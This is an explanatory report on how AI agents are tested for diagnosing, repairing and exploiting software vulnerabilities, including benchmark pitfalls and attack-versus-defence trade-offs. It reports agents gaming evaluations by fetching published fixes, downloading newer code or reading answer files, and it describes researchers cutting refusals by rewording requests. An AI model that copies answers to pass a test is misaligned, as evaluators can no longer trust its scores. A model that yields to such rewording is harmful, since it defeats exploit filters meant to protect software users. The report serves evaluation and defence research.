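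Evaluators can report two scores, one for all tasks and one for the tasks in which the root cause was visible to the agent. The second score is better evidence of how well the agent diagnoses vulnerabilities, but it should not replace the first, because an agent that reads little code would see few root causes and could still do well on those few.

Because a missing line may not have mattered and a visible one may not be enough to explain the bug, the most direct test is to rerun the same tasks with the full text and change nothing else. If the full text does not fit, evaluators can use a window that keeps the relevant function and its callers, or move the function to the start of the input to test for a position effect. To test judges, evaluators can have them grade the same answers twice, once with the shortened material and once with all of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026)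 also recommends paired runs for compaction, because a task can fail after compaction for an unrelated reason.

Such a comparison depends on how many tasks change in each direction. Suppose an agent solves 12 of 100 tasks only with the full text and 4 only with the shortened text, so the full text raises its score by eight percentage points. Because agents do not give the same answer on every run, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time even if the cut made no difference. Running each task several times with and without the cut would show whether the cut caused the eight-point difference.

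## Leaked answers and faulty test set-ups

Truncation hides code that an agent needs, but a test can also reveal the answer. If an agent finds the published fix for pjsip, it can name the faulty comparison, explain the four missing bytes and submit a working patch without diagnosing anything. Graders will accept all three answers because they are correct. Other faults in a test make correct answers count as wrong.

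### How agents find the published fix

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where a model gets information that improperly reveals a task's solution. The information can come from the web, the repository's history, files the evaluators left within reach, or the model's training data. Hamin and Edelman wrote for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

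*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a run in which Claude Code found the fix for a bug online. The agent ran with its default settings, which include web search. The bug was in xz, a Go library for compressed data. After reading the bug description, the agent made four web requests, and the last one opened the maintainers' fix. Its patch passed the tests, and the agent cited the page it had copied from in its closing message.

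An agent can also get the fix by downloading a newer version of the software, without using a search engine. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing ordinary software bugs, in which agents had internet access to install the software they needed. OpenAI's o3 used this access to download newer versions of the libraries it had to repair, and read the corrected code.

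A careless copy of a repository may include later versions of the code, and even earlier versions can help an agent find the answer. Le and colleagues gave an agent the full history of bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages. According to the bug description, an old bug had returned. The agent looked up the fix for the old bug, which contained the change needed to fix the new one, and followed it almost line for line.

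It is debatable whether this was a leak. Le and colleagues count it as one, although they agree that a developer would have done the same. NIST's definition of contamination covers only information that would be unavailable in the realistic setting. Anyone repairing the bug would have had the earlier fix, so under that definition only later commits count as contamination. The agent did have to recognise that the old mistake had recurred, but that is much easier than finding the mistake unaided.

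Evaluators sometimes leave the answer in files that the agent can read. An early version of Le and colleagues' set-up stored the maintainers' patch in the same directory as the build scripts that agents needed. When the researchers recreated this arrangement for a bug in PHP, the agent found a configuration file that pointed to the patch, and its edits were identical to the maintainers'. NIST made a similar mistake with Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, by leaving a solution in a configuration file.

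Answers from training data are harder to detect because the agent doesn't have to look anything up. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that attacked a known vulnerability in D-Tale, a program for viewing data. The agent used the program's built-in secret key without searching for it, apparently from memory. An agent could recall a root cause from an advisory in the same way, and its explanation would look like ordinary reasoning.

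Estimates of how often agents use leaked answers vary widely. Hamin and Edelman found successful contamination in 0.3% of their Cybench logs and 0.1% of their SWE-bench Verified logs, and call these lower bounds. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit, DeepSWE, in which 18% to 25% of Claude Opus's successes on SWE-bench Pro came from the repository's history. Neither set of figures is a good guide to the rate in vulnerability tests, because the models, tasks and set-ups differ.

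Vulnerability tests are exposed to leaked answers. Le and colleagues reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that six, including SEC-bench and ARVO, keep the full repository history. SEC-bench's containers also allow internet connections. Unless Shen and colleagues blocked both routes, some of the agents' SEC-bench patches that closely resembled the developer's may have been copied during the run rather than memorised in training.

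### 112 bugs and the maintainers' own tests

Le and colleagues, who work at Northwestern University, also measured how much a score depends on the way evaluators test a patch. They collected 112 bugs from 84 open-source projects: 25 bugs in C or C++, 62 in Go and 25 in Rust. In every case the maintainers had added or changed tests as part of their fix. Each patch by an agent went through four steps:

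1. Rebuild the program with the patch.
2. Run the proof-of-concept input ten times and check that it never triggers the crash.
3. Run the project's existing tests.
4. Add the maintainers' new tests and run the tests again.

A bug in PHP's `range()` function, which produces a list of values, shows what the last step adds. The function added up numeric codes for the types of its two arguments to decide whether both were strings. Some pairs of a number and a string gave a misleading total, so the function treated the number as a string and crashed. The maintainers replaced the addition with a direct check of the types. Another possible patch throws an error just before the crash if either argument isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the second rejects calls such as `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. It therefore fails the maintainers'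 new test, which makes this call.

The researchers ran three Claude models in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with build instructions but without the proof-of-concept input:

| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed existing tests | Passed maintainers' new tests | Stopped the crash but failed the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 |
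| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped a crash failed the maintainers' tests. PatchBench found a similar gap using a different method, so the gap is probably not an artefact of either test. The improvement between models is harder to interpret. Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, so the last row reflects a larger model as well as a newer one. Newer models may also have seen more of the fixes in training.

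A correct diagnosis can lead to a bad patch, as in libsndfile, so failing the maintainers' tests doesn't prove that the agent misunderstood the bug. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* that such tests can also encode the location of the root cause and the best repair strategy, so a sound repair of another kind might fail. Le and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate on these tests as a lower bound on patch quality. They also selected projects that build quickly and add tests with their fixes, so the percentages may not hold for less well-maintained software.

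From this work and their experience of running such tests, they list nine pitfalls:

| Part of the test | Pitfall | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Build and test instructions | Agents that receive them can check their own patches more easily |
| Agent | Internet access | The agent can look up the fix |
| Test software | Wrong file permissions | The agent can read the answer, or cannot install what it needs |
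| Test software | Time limits and hidden behaviour | A run ends before the agent has finished |
| Test software | Tests written by the agent | They clash with the evaluators' tests |
| Dataset | A weak test of success | A patch that only hides the symptom passes |
| Dataset | Form of the proof-of-concept input | A readable program reveals more than a binary file |
| Dataset | Source of the code | The repository's history may contain the fix |
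| Dataset | Choice of programming languages | The other factors matter more in some languages than in others |

### Instructions that raise the score

Le and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.0 on all 112 bugs with and without instructions for building and testing the program. It stopped 92% of the C and C++ crashes with instructions and 72% without them. The instructions made little difference for Rust (84% with, 80% without), and results for Go were slightly worse with them (69.4% with, 72.6% without). This makes sense because Go and Rust projects mostly use the same standard commands, whereas each C project may have its own build procedure.

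The 20-point gain amounts to five of 25 bugs, and the researchers ran each version only once. Even if the instructions never made a result worse, a five-to-zero split would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The share of C and C++ patches that passed the maintainers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%, a difference of two bugs. The instructions may therefore have mostly helped the agent stop the crash, as replay feedback did for kernel bugs.

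The form of the proof-of-concept input may matter more. In the Go tasks, this input is a short program that calls the vulnerable function. Sonnet 4.0 stopped 59 of 62 crashes when it could read the program and 43 when it could not, but reading it helped the model pass the maintainers' tests for only four more bugs. Binary inputs made no difference in C and C++, but the agent already had a sanitizer report for those bugs and stopped 23 of 25 crashes without the input, so it had little room to improve.

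### Faults that lower the score

When Le and colleagues used Claude Code, some runs took tens of minutes longer than their commands should have needed. Claude Code was sending each shell command to a smaller model for a safety check, but the researchers' system had no connection to that model. Claude Code waited about 120 seconds for each check, then ran the command anyway. At that rate, 15 commands would use up the study's usual limit of 30 minutes per bug.

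The agent's transcript did not show the delay. The researchers found it by comparing running times with a log of all requests to the models, and fixed it with a setting that redirected the checks. An evaluator without that log could easily have concluded that the model was bad at large projects, where agents need to run more commands.

In Fiber, a web framework written in Go, an agent fixed the root cause of a bug and rewrote an existing test to cover the fix. The maintainers had changed the same test in their own fix. The grading program could not insert their version into the file the agent had edited, so it recorded a failure. Such clashes affected up to about 32% of the bugs in a full run. If they were equally common among good and bad patches, they would reduce a true pass rate of 48% to about 33%.

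Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files before adding the maintainers' tests. NIST's version of SWE-bench Verified likewise restores test files before grading, which also prevents agents from passing by editing the tests.

A test can also be too strict. Gatti Pinheiro, an independent researcher, describes such a case in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026). The benchmark, CVE-Bench, has 20 vulnerabilities in Python projects. Many of the maintainers' fixes came without tests, so Claude Sonnet wrote the security tests from the advisory, the code and the fix. Gatti Pinheiro checked that each test failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the repaired one.

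In May 2026, Gatti Pinheiro corrected the results because five security tests had rejected valid fixes that differed from the maintainers'. The correction raised each model's solve rate by 3 to 7 percentage points, or two to four of its 60 runs. The ranking stayed the same, but the differences between OpenAI's models and Poolside's Laguna models became statistically significant. That significance is somewhat doubtful because each model's 60 runs cover only 20 vulnerabilities, with three prompts for each.

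A test that requires the maintainers' exact approach still fails on the vulnerable version and passes on the repaired one, so running it on those two versions cannot show that it is too strict. Evaluators would also need to run it on at least one other valid fix, written in a different way.

An unrelated benchmark, also called CVE-Bench, had tests that were too lenient. It asks agents to exploit a known vulnerability. NIST found that some agents overloaded the server with data instead, and the grader counted this as a success. At least 4.8% of the logs from NIST's internal version contained such a success. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that closing loopholes in the public version lowered agents' success rates.

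### Remedies and their limits

Most remedies block only one or two of the ways in which an agent can get the answer:

| Remedy | Web | Repository history | Evaluators' files | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network access | Blocked | Open | Open | Open |
| History removed | Open | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Answers kept outside the agent's container | Open | Open | Blocked | Open |
| Private tasks | Partly blocked | Open | Open | Partly blocked |
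| Bugs newer than the training data | Open | Open | Open | Mostly blocked |
| Altered code | Partly blocked | Partly blocked | Open | Partly blocked |

An agent with a shell can still download files after its web tools are turned off. Le and colleagues prevent this by using a network that reaches only the model, so evaluators have to install everything the agent will need before the run. Gatti Pinheiro also withheld the shell. The Laguna models tried to call it anyway in 22 of their 120 runs, sometimes for several of their 20 turns, while OpenAI's models never did. Withholding the shell may therefore explain part of the gap between the two families.

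Deleting the whole commit history stops an agent from reading later commits, but it also removes old commits that a real engineer would use. Keeping the old commits makes the task more realistic but risks another case like bluemonday. Evaluators who care mainly about unaided diagnosis should probably delete the whole history.

Keeping tasks private stops the benchmark's own answers from spreading, but it doesn't help much if the tasks come from public vulnerabilities, because the advisories and fixes are already online. Recent bugs protect better against memorized answers, but few are available at any time, and they stop being new when the next model arrives. *VulnBump* (2026), a test of updating vulnerable dependencies, has 43 repositories, and for 40 of them it used versions that predate its model's training cutoff. 1Password had only six new vulnerabilities to test.

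A model may have seen the corrected code in training even if the advisory came out later, because maintainers often publish a fix months before the advisory. This could be true of the 16 vulnerabilities, out of Gatti Pinheiro's 20, that were disclosed after March 2026.

Altering the code, as Shen and colleagues did for PatchBench, protects against leaked answers better when a test asks for a patch than when it asks for an explanation. An agent that remembers the cause of a bug, such as mruby starting to pack arguments one too late, can still give that explanation after the code has been altered.

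The security company depthfirst combined several of these remedies and then looked for signs that agents had memorized answers. In depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026), agents without network access search for vulnerabilities in repositories whose history ends at the tested commit. The company ran every example on frontier models and removed any in which an agent cited a CVE number or identified a vulnerability without reading the file that contained the root cause. It removed the whole example rather than just the suspicious run, so all agents face the same tasks. The benchmark has 253 examples with 910 vulnerabilities.

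This check is sensible, but an agent that remembered the pjsip bug would probably still pass, because it would open `stun_msg.c` to confirm the answer. The check could also reject a legitimate success if the agent had worked out the flaw from the calling code. Because depthfirst audited the examples with current models, later models may remember examples that these did not. The company also sells security products and includes its own system in the published comparison. It does not report how many examples it removed, and the scored examples are private, so outsiders cannot easily check the audit.

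Any such audit needs complete transcripts. VulnBump did not keep them for Claude Code, so it could not check whether the agent had looked up fixes, which would have given it an advantage over a competitor without web access. NIST uses language models to search transcripts for cheating and has people confirm the successful cases.

Searching only for the exact fix misses many leaks. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) counts a confirmed leak on SWE-bench Pro when an agent displayed the fixing commit and then solved the task, which leaves out agents that read a similar edit in a nearby commit or a commit message that revealed the location of the fix. The study also compares scores on the original repositories with scores on versions cleaned of leaks. This comparison can detect these indirect leaks, though some of the difference will be random variation between runs.

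## What the scores show about attack and defence

Knowing the cause of a vulnerability is useful both for repairing it and for exploiting it. Better diagnosis could therefore help either defenders or attackers, and a score that measures only diagnosis doesn't show which side it would help.

### How each side uses a diagnosis

Defenders first have to sort their crashes, because a fuzzer can report the same bug hundreds of times. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, hosts OSS-CRS, a framework for systems that find and patch vulnerabilities automatically. According to OpenSSF's *Meeting Notes* (2026), OSS-CRS now has a triage mode that removes duplicate crashes, groups the rest and writes reports for the systems that produce patches. If it groups crashes from two different bugs together, a patch for one bug may leave the other unfixed, with nobody looking for it.

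A diagnosis guides the repair and can lead engineers to similar bugs, such as other length checks in pjsip that leave out the header.

Attackers need to judge whether a flaw is worth their time, and the four-byte over-read in pjsip probably isn't. They also study published fixes. Anyone who reads the pjsip patch can see what was wrong, and products that include an old copy of the library stay vulnerable until their makers update it. Security researchers call a flaw with a public fix an N-day and one unknown to the maintainers a zero-day. For an N-day, the maintainers have already done most of the diagnosis.

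### Twenty attacks on smart contracts

An experiment from early 2026 suggests that exploiting a flaw is harder for an agent than diagnosing it. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason, security engineers at the venture capital firm a16z, describe testing Codex with GPT-5.4 on 20 past attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Each contract relied on a price that an attacker could distort.

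The agent received the contract's address, ordinary development tools and an instruction to find the price manipulation vulnerability and write an exploit. An exploit counted if it made more than $100 on a private copy of the blockchain. On the first run the agent succeeded in 10 cases, but it had used a public data service to look up the real attacks and copied from them. After Park and Gleason blocked these lookups, it succeeded in two. They then used the 20 incidents to write guidance that covered every type of flaw in the test and included attack plans. With this guidance, the agent succeeded in 14.

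Park and Gleason report that the agent correctly identified the core vulnerability every time, even when its exploit failed, and conclude that finding a flaw and exploiting it are different capabilities. That conclusion is probably right, but their experiment is weak evidence that the agent found the flaws, because they did not score its diagnoses and the prompt had already named the type of flaw. They also report the correct diagnoses while discussing the runs with guidance, so the claim may not cover the 18 failures without guidance. The fall from ten exploits to two shows how much the leak had helped, but not that the diagnoses stayed equally good.

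The rise from two to 14 is just as hard to interpret. The improvement came from the attack plans if the agent had already understood every flaw, but otherwise some of it came from better diagnosis. Guidance that explained only the flaws would have distinguished between these explanations.

Some attempts failed because the agent misjudged whether the flaw was usable. Several times it found the right approach but underestimated the profit and gave up. When Park and Gleason lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100, the same agent persisted longer and succeeded more often. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 3% to 30% without guidance and 48% to 86% with it.

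### Tests of reproduction, repair and exploitation

Larger benchmarks test the steps on either side of diagnosis. *CyberGym* (Wang et al., 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce known bugs. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) and OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* cover the whole sequence from finding a bug to fixing it. Two benchmarks from May 2026 test exploitation. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) uses 898 vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8 alone.

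| Test | What the agent receives | What it must produce | A leading 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, level 1 | Code before the fix, description of the bug | Input that triggers the bug | 83.1%, Claude Mythos Preview |
| CyberGym-E2E, full task | Code and build tools | Crashing input, and a patch that passes the tests | 65.9%, GPT-5.4 |
| CyberGym-E2E, patch only | The same, plus a crashing input and crash log | Patch that passes the tests | 87.1%, GPT-5.4 |
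| CRSBench, fixing | Vulnerable project, sometimes with the commit that introduced the bug | Patch that passes the tests | 87.3%, GPT-5.4 |
| ExploitGym | Code, description and crashing input | Unauthorised code execution through that bug | 42.4%, GPT-6 Astra |
| ExploitBench | Code, description and developer patch | Steps towards an exploit, ending in code execution | 100%, GPT-6 Astra |

An older benchmark, BountyBench, has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching 40 vulnerabilities in web applications. In 2025, OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 36 of them (90%) and exploited 13 (32.5%). Based on those results, agents seemed much better at defence than at attack. Agents have since become far better at exploitation, but the 2026 scores come from tests on other software, so the difference between the old and new scores doesn't measure the improvement.

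### Reproducing and repairing bugs

The best agents in the original CyberGym paper reproduced about 20% of the bugs. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1%, and several companies now claim more than 90%, according to depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*. The rise is too large to dismiss, but the samples differ. According to the consultancy website Tech Jack Solutions, the paper's results cover 300 tasks, while Mythos Preview attempted all 1,507.

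Further gains will be hard to interpret. depthfirst found that some apparent failures came from mismatched crash traces or from contradictions between the bug's description, the patch and the reference answer, so it considers a difference between 90% and 95% uninformative. The agent also starts with a description of the bug, so even a perfect score would not show that it could diagnose a crash without one.

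CyberGym-E2E's patch-only task is closer to root-cause analysis, since the agent starts from a crash and has to work out what to change. Newer models passed 83% to 87% of these tasks, but only 38% to 66% of the full tasks, where they had to find a bug first. Shi and colleagues conclude that discovery is harder for agents than repair. When GPT-5.4 had produced a crash itself, it wrote a passing patch 97% of the time, compared with 87% on the patch-only task. This is probably because the bugs an agent can find by itself tend to be easy ones.

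Part of the gap between finding and repairing vulnerabilities comes from limited budgets. When Shi and colleagues removed the $10 spending limit on each task, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 37.9% to 62.6% on the full task but only from 84.1% to 85.8% on the patch-only task.

The full task is also a weak test of whether an agent can diagnose a particular bug, because the agent may fix any bug it finds. Only 22.2% of GPT-5.4's attempts also stopped the crash that the benchmark's builders intended. Shi and colleagues also count patches that only guard the crash site as successes. They describe such patches as a small fraction, but PatchBench found a wide gap between stopped crashes and valid repairs on bugs whose cause lies off the crash stack.

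CRSBench gives some evidence that agents repair fewer vulnerabilities when the fix is further from the crash. Its 304 vulnerabilities come from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and from a set written by Team Atlanta, which competed in the challenge. Agents fixed 89.6% of vulnerabilities when the repair was in the function at the top of the crash stack, and 80.8% when it was in a different file. The patches had to withstand several crashing inputs and pass the project's tests, so this drop is better evidence than if each patch had been checked by replaying a single crashing input.

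In some CRSBench tasks the agent receives the commit that introduced the bug, which greatly narrows the search. Agents fixed 88% of the bugs in those tasks and 84% in the others. This four-point gap may not reflect how much the commit helps, because one group of tasks may be harder than the other. Judging from the numbers of trials, the two groups appear to contain different vulnerabilities, 206 in one and 98 in the other.

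Fixing vulnerabilities cost less than finding them. In a run on 51 of the vulnerabilities, Claude Opus 4.6 found 47 at an average of $10.91 per attempt and fixed 42 of those at $1.19. A conventional fuzzer is still worth running, because it found 80 of the full 304 vulnerabilities, including six that the agent had missed.

### Exploiting known bugs

ExploitBench gives every agent the developer patch. Lee and Brumley divide the path from the patch to a full exploit into 16 steps that a program can verify without a judge. The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached a given stage in the best of three runs.

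| Model | Reached the patched code | Triggered the bug | Executed code of its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 |

All of these models had the location of the mistake and the maintainers' fix, but only one could often exploit it. (GPT-5.5 managed one full exploit when run in Codex.) This is the clearest evidence that having the right location for a flaw, which is all that many diagnosis benchmarks score, does not predict the ability to exploit it. It is weaker evidence about deeper understanding. Lee and Brumley treat reaching the patched code as mostly a matter of reading the patch.

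By default, ExploitGym gives the agent a crashing input but not the patch. In May 2026, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, with a limit of two hours for each vulnerability. These scores count only exploits that a judge model accepted as using the given bug. On 58 runs that experts had labelled, one judge was right every time, and the other, Claude Opus 4.6, wrongly accepted two of the 28 exploits that used a different bug. Mythos Preview captured the secret that proves code execution in 226 tasks, and only Claude Opus 4.6 judged its runs. If it wrongly accepted exploits at the same rate there, the true score would be about 152 instead of 157.

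Those results come from programs with standard defences switched off. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, successes fell from 157 to 45 for Mythos Preview, from 120 to 21 for GPT-5.5 and from 54 to 3 for GPT-5.4. A bug's diagnosis is the same whether the defences are on or off, so most of the difference between these figures comes from skills other than diagnosis.

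By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had reported ExploitGym scores of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran both models without a six-hour time limit, but says this had little impact because they are fast. The May results came from two-hour runs, so they are not strictly comparable with these. On ExploitBench, Astra scored 100%, GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5% and Claude Opus 5 70%.

The public fixes for those 41 bugs may have been in the models' training data, so OpenAI built a second set of 20 V8 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this set and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits. The drop from 100% can't all be attributed to memorisation, because the new test also requires exploits against official Chrome releases, and OpenAI warns that some of the 20 bugs may not allow code execution at all. Running Astra on older bugs under the new rules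 would show how much of the drop comes from the rules.

### Whether diagnosis predicts exploitation

Three models appear in both repair benchmarks and in ExploitGym, each with its maker's own coding agent. Their repair scores are a rough measure of diagnosis:

| Model | CyberGym-E2E, patch only | CRSBench, fixing | CyberGym-E2E, full task | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 87.3% | 65.9% | 54 of 898 |
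| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 86.3% | 37.9% | 15 of 898 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 86.6% | 43.8% | 12 of 898 |

GPT-5.4 exploited more than four times as many vulnerabilities as Gemini 3.1 Pro, although their repair scores differ by only four percentage points on one benchmark and less than one on the other. The difference in exploitation could not have been predicted from the repair scores alone. It may be even larger than measured, because GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks for safety reasons.

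This comparison probably understates how relevant diagnosis is. Scores near the top of a scale leave little room for differences between models, and a patch can pass these tests without fixing the root cause. Stricter tests separate the models more and might predict exploitation better. GPT-5.4 also came first in every column, but with only three models that could easily be luck.

Sometimes a good diagnosis makes the exploit possible. Wang, Schiller and colleagues describe a V8 bug whose supplied input crashed a developer build but caused only a harmless error in the ordinary one. An agent that only described the crash would have stopped there, but GPT-5.4 worked out that the fault depended on a more general property of the input than the example suggested. This led it to a harmful variant, and eventually to code execution with the defences off.

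Agents can also overlook a usable flaw. Claude Opus 4.7 exploited seven vulnerabilities in ExploitGym, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, and spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped after deciding that a bug was not exploitable. Some of those verdicts may have been right, since not every task has a known exploit. But agents exploited 239 of the vulnerabilities in at least one run, so a verdict of "not exploitable" was wrong for those. Counting these wrong verdicts would directly measure how well agents recognise exploitable bugs, which attackers need to do and defenders also do when deciding what to fix first.

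How long an agent keeps trying also affects these results. In ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 reached the middle of the scale on 22 bugs instead of 13 when it was prompted to continue. Similar prompts halved Gemini 3.1 Pro's count from 16 to eight, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) studies this problem on the same 41 bugs, in a setup where a model can end its run by declaring further progress infeasible.

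An agent can even succeed without using the flaw it was asked to diagnose. GPT-5.5 achieved unauthorised code execution in 210 ExploitGym tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different bug. It often noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the given one. An attacker would be satisfied with either bug, but a defender would still not know how serious the original one was.

### How laboratories and AISI judge cyber capability

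The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before and after release, uses a suite of 95 narrow tasks covering reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography, vulnerability research and exploitation, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. Vulnerability research presumably involves diagnosis, but a model's average across all these skills could rise without its diagnosis improving.

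AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew by a factor of 2.8 a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimate was revised in February 2026 to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* adds that the newest models are beginning to exceed what the suite can measure.

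AISI's other main test is the cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent has to carry out a long attack from start to finish. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models, and that it planned to add active monitoring and incident response. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a successful attack in a test, like a correct explanation, may be the result of a shortcut.

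OpenAI bases its thresholds on what a model can do to a target. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* summarises the two ways a model can reach Critical, the level OpenAI assigned to Astra. The model must be able to either find zero-days and build working exploits for them across hardened systems without help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

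The evidence that OpenAI published for Astra matches this definition. Besides the two exploit benchmarks, it includes expert-led tests in which Astra used previously unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers and gain extra privileges on hardened operating systems. SRE-Bench, in which a model must work out a program's core logic without its source code, comes closest to testing understanding. Astra solved 88.0% of those tasks on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

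The security firm Irregular tested Astra on real targets with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are only approximate.

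Anthropic's published evidence includes results on reproducing vulnerabilities. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the CyberGym score of 83.1% comes from the system card for Mythos Preview, where Anthropic reports its tests of the model.

None of these published results measures root-cause analysis separately. The laboratories and AISI may have unpublished scores for it, but they base their public conclusions on whether an attack worked, how long a task the model could complete and how well the target was defended. This is sensible for a threshold meant to limit harm, because an attack can succeed without a correct explanation of the vulnerability. A root-cause analysis score might still give early warning if it rose before exploitation scores did. Current repair scores can't do this, because models that could complete only 1% or 2% of ExploitGym's tasks already repaired more than 80% of crashes.

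### Which side gains more

The case for defence starts with the fact that maintainers control the code. They have the source, the tests and the people who wrote the program. A valid repair removes the flaw for every attacker at once. Better diagnosis should also catch fixes that address only a symptom. CyberGym found 34 zero-days this way, along with 18 incomplete patches for bugs that maintainers thought they had fixed.

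Access rules can favour defenders too. OpenAI lets ordinary users of Astra review and patch code but blocks requests for exploits. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues tested OpenAI's filters on GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of runs before the agent used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit. They used ordinary prompts and did not try to evade the filters. Park and Gleason significantly reduced their agent's refusals by replacing the word "exploit" and explaining why the work was necessary.

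Such rules work less well for diagnosis itself. A request to explain why a program crashes looks the same whether it comes from a maintainer or an attacker, and refusing such requests would lose most of the defensive value. One company's restrictions also become less effective as others catch up. AISI found that two open-weight models, which anyone can run without the maker's filters, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

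The case for attack depends on slow patching. ExploitBench's task is what an attacker does after a fix comes out. The best model completed it for 18 of the 41 bugs in May 2026, and Astra had a perfect score by September. For an N-day, what matters is who acts first after publication:

exposure = time until the fix is installed − time until an exploit works, or zero if the fix comes first

Suppose an organisation installs a fix 30 days after publication, and attackers need 20 days to write an exploit. The organisation is exposed for 10 days. If agents cut the attackers' time to two days, its exposure rises to 28 days. If the organisation also installs the fix sooner, after five days, its exposure falls to three days.

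Better diagnosis helps maintainers write a patch, but it may do little to get the patch installed sooner once it is published. The delay after publication comes from testing the update, shipping it in other products and restarting machines. Earlier and better repairs are likely to matter more where updates are automatic and quick, but the attackers' gain could easily be larger where old software stays in use for months.

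Evaluators could measure some of this directly. The most useful experiment would give agents the same bugs with and without a verified explanation of the cause, and ask some to repair the program and others to exploit it. Comparing success rates with and without the explanation would show how much diagnosis helps defenders produce valid repairs and attackers produce working exploits. 1Password has run a small version of the repair experiment. ExploitGym could be used for the exploit experiment because its builders can include or withhold the patch, though a patch reveals somewhat less than an explanation.

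The experiment needs many bugs. If an explanation raised the exploitation rate from 40% to 50%, a comparison of two groups of 100 runs could easily miss the increase, while two groups of 898 would almost certainly be enough to detect it. The repairs would need tests at least as strict as PatchBench's, and the exploits should be tested against the defences that real systems use. Otherwise the benchmark would overstate the gains in both repair and exploitation, possibly by different amounts.

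Two more measurements would have to come from outside the benchmarks. One is the time from a published fix to a working exploit, with and without an agent, on bugs newer than the model's training data. The other is the time real users take to install the same fixes. Subtracting the first from the second gives how long each product's users are exposed to a working exploit, and shows where faster diagnosis would leave them worse off.
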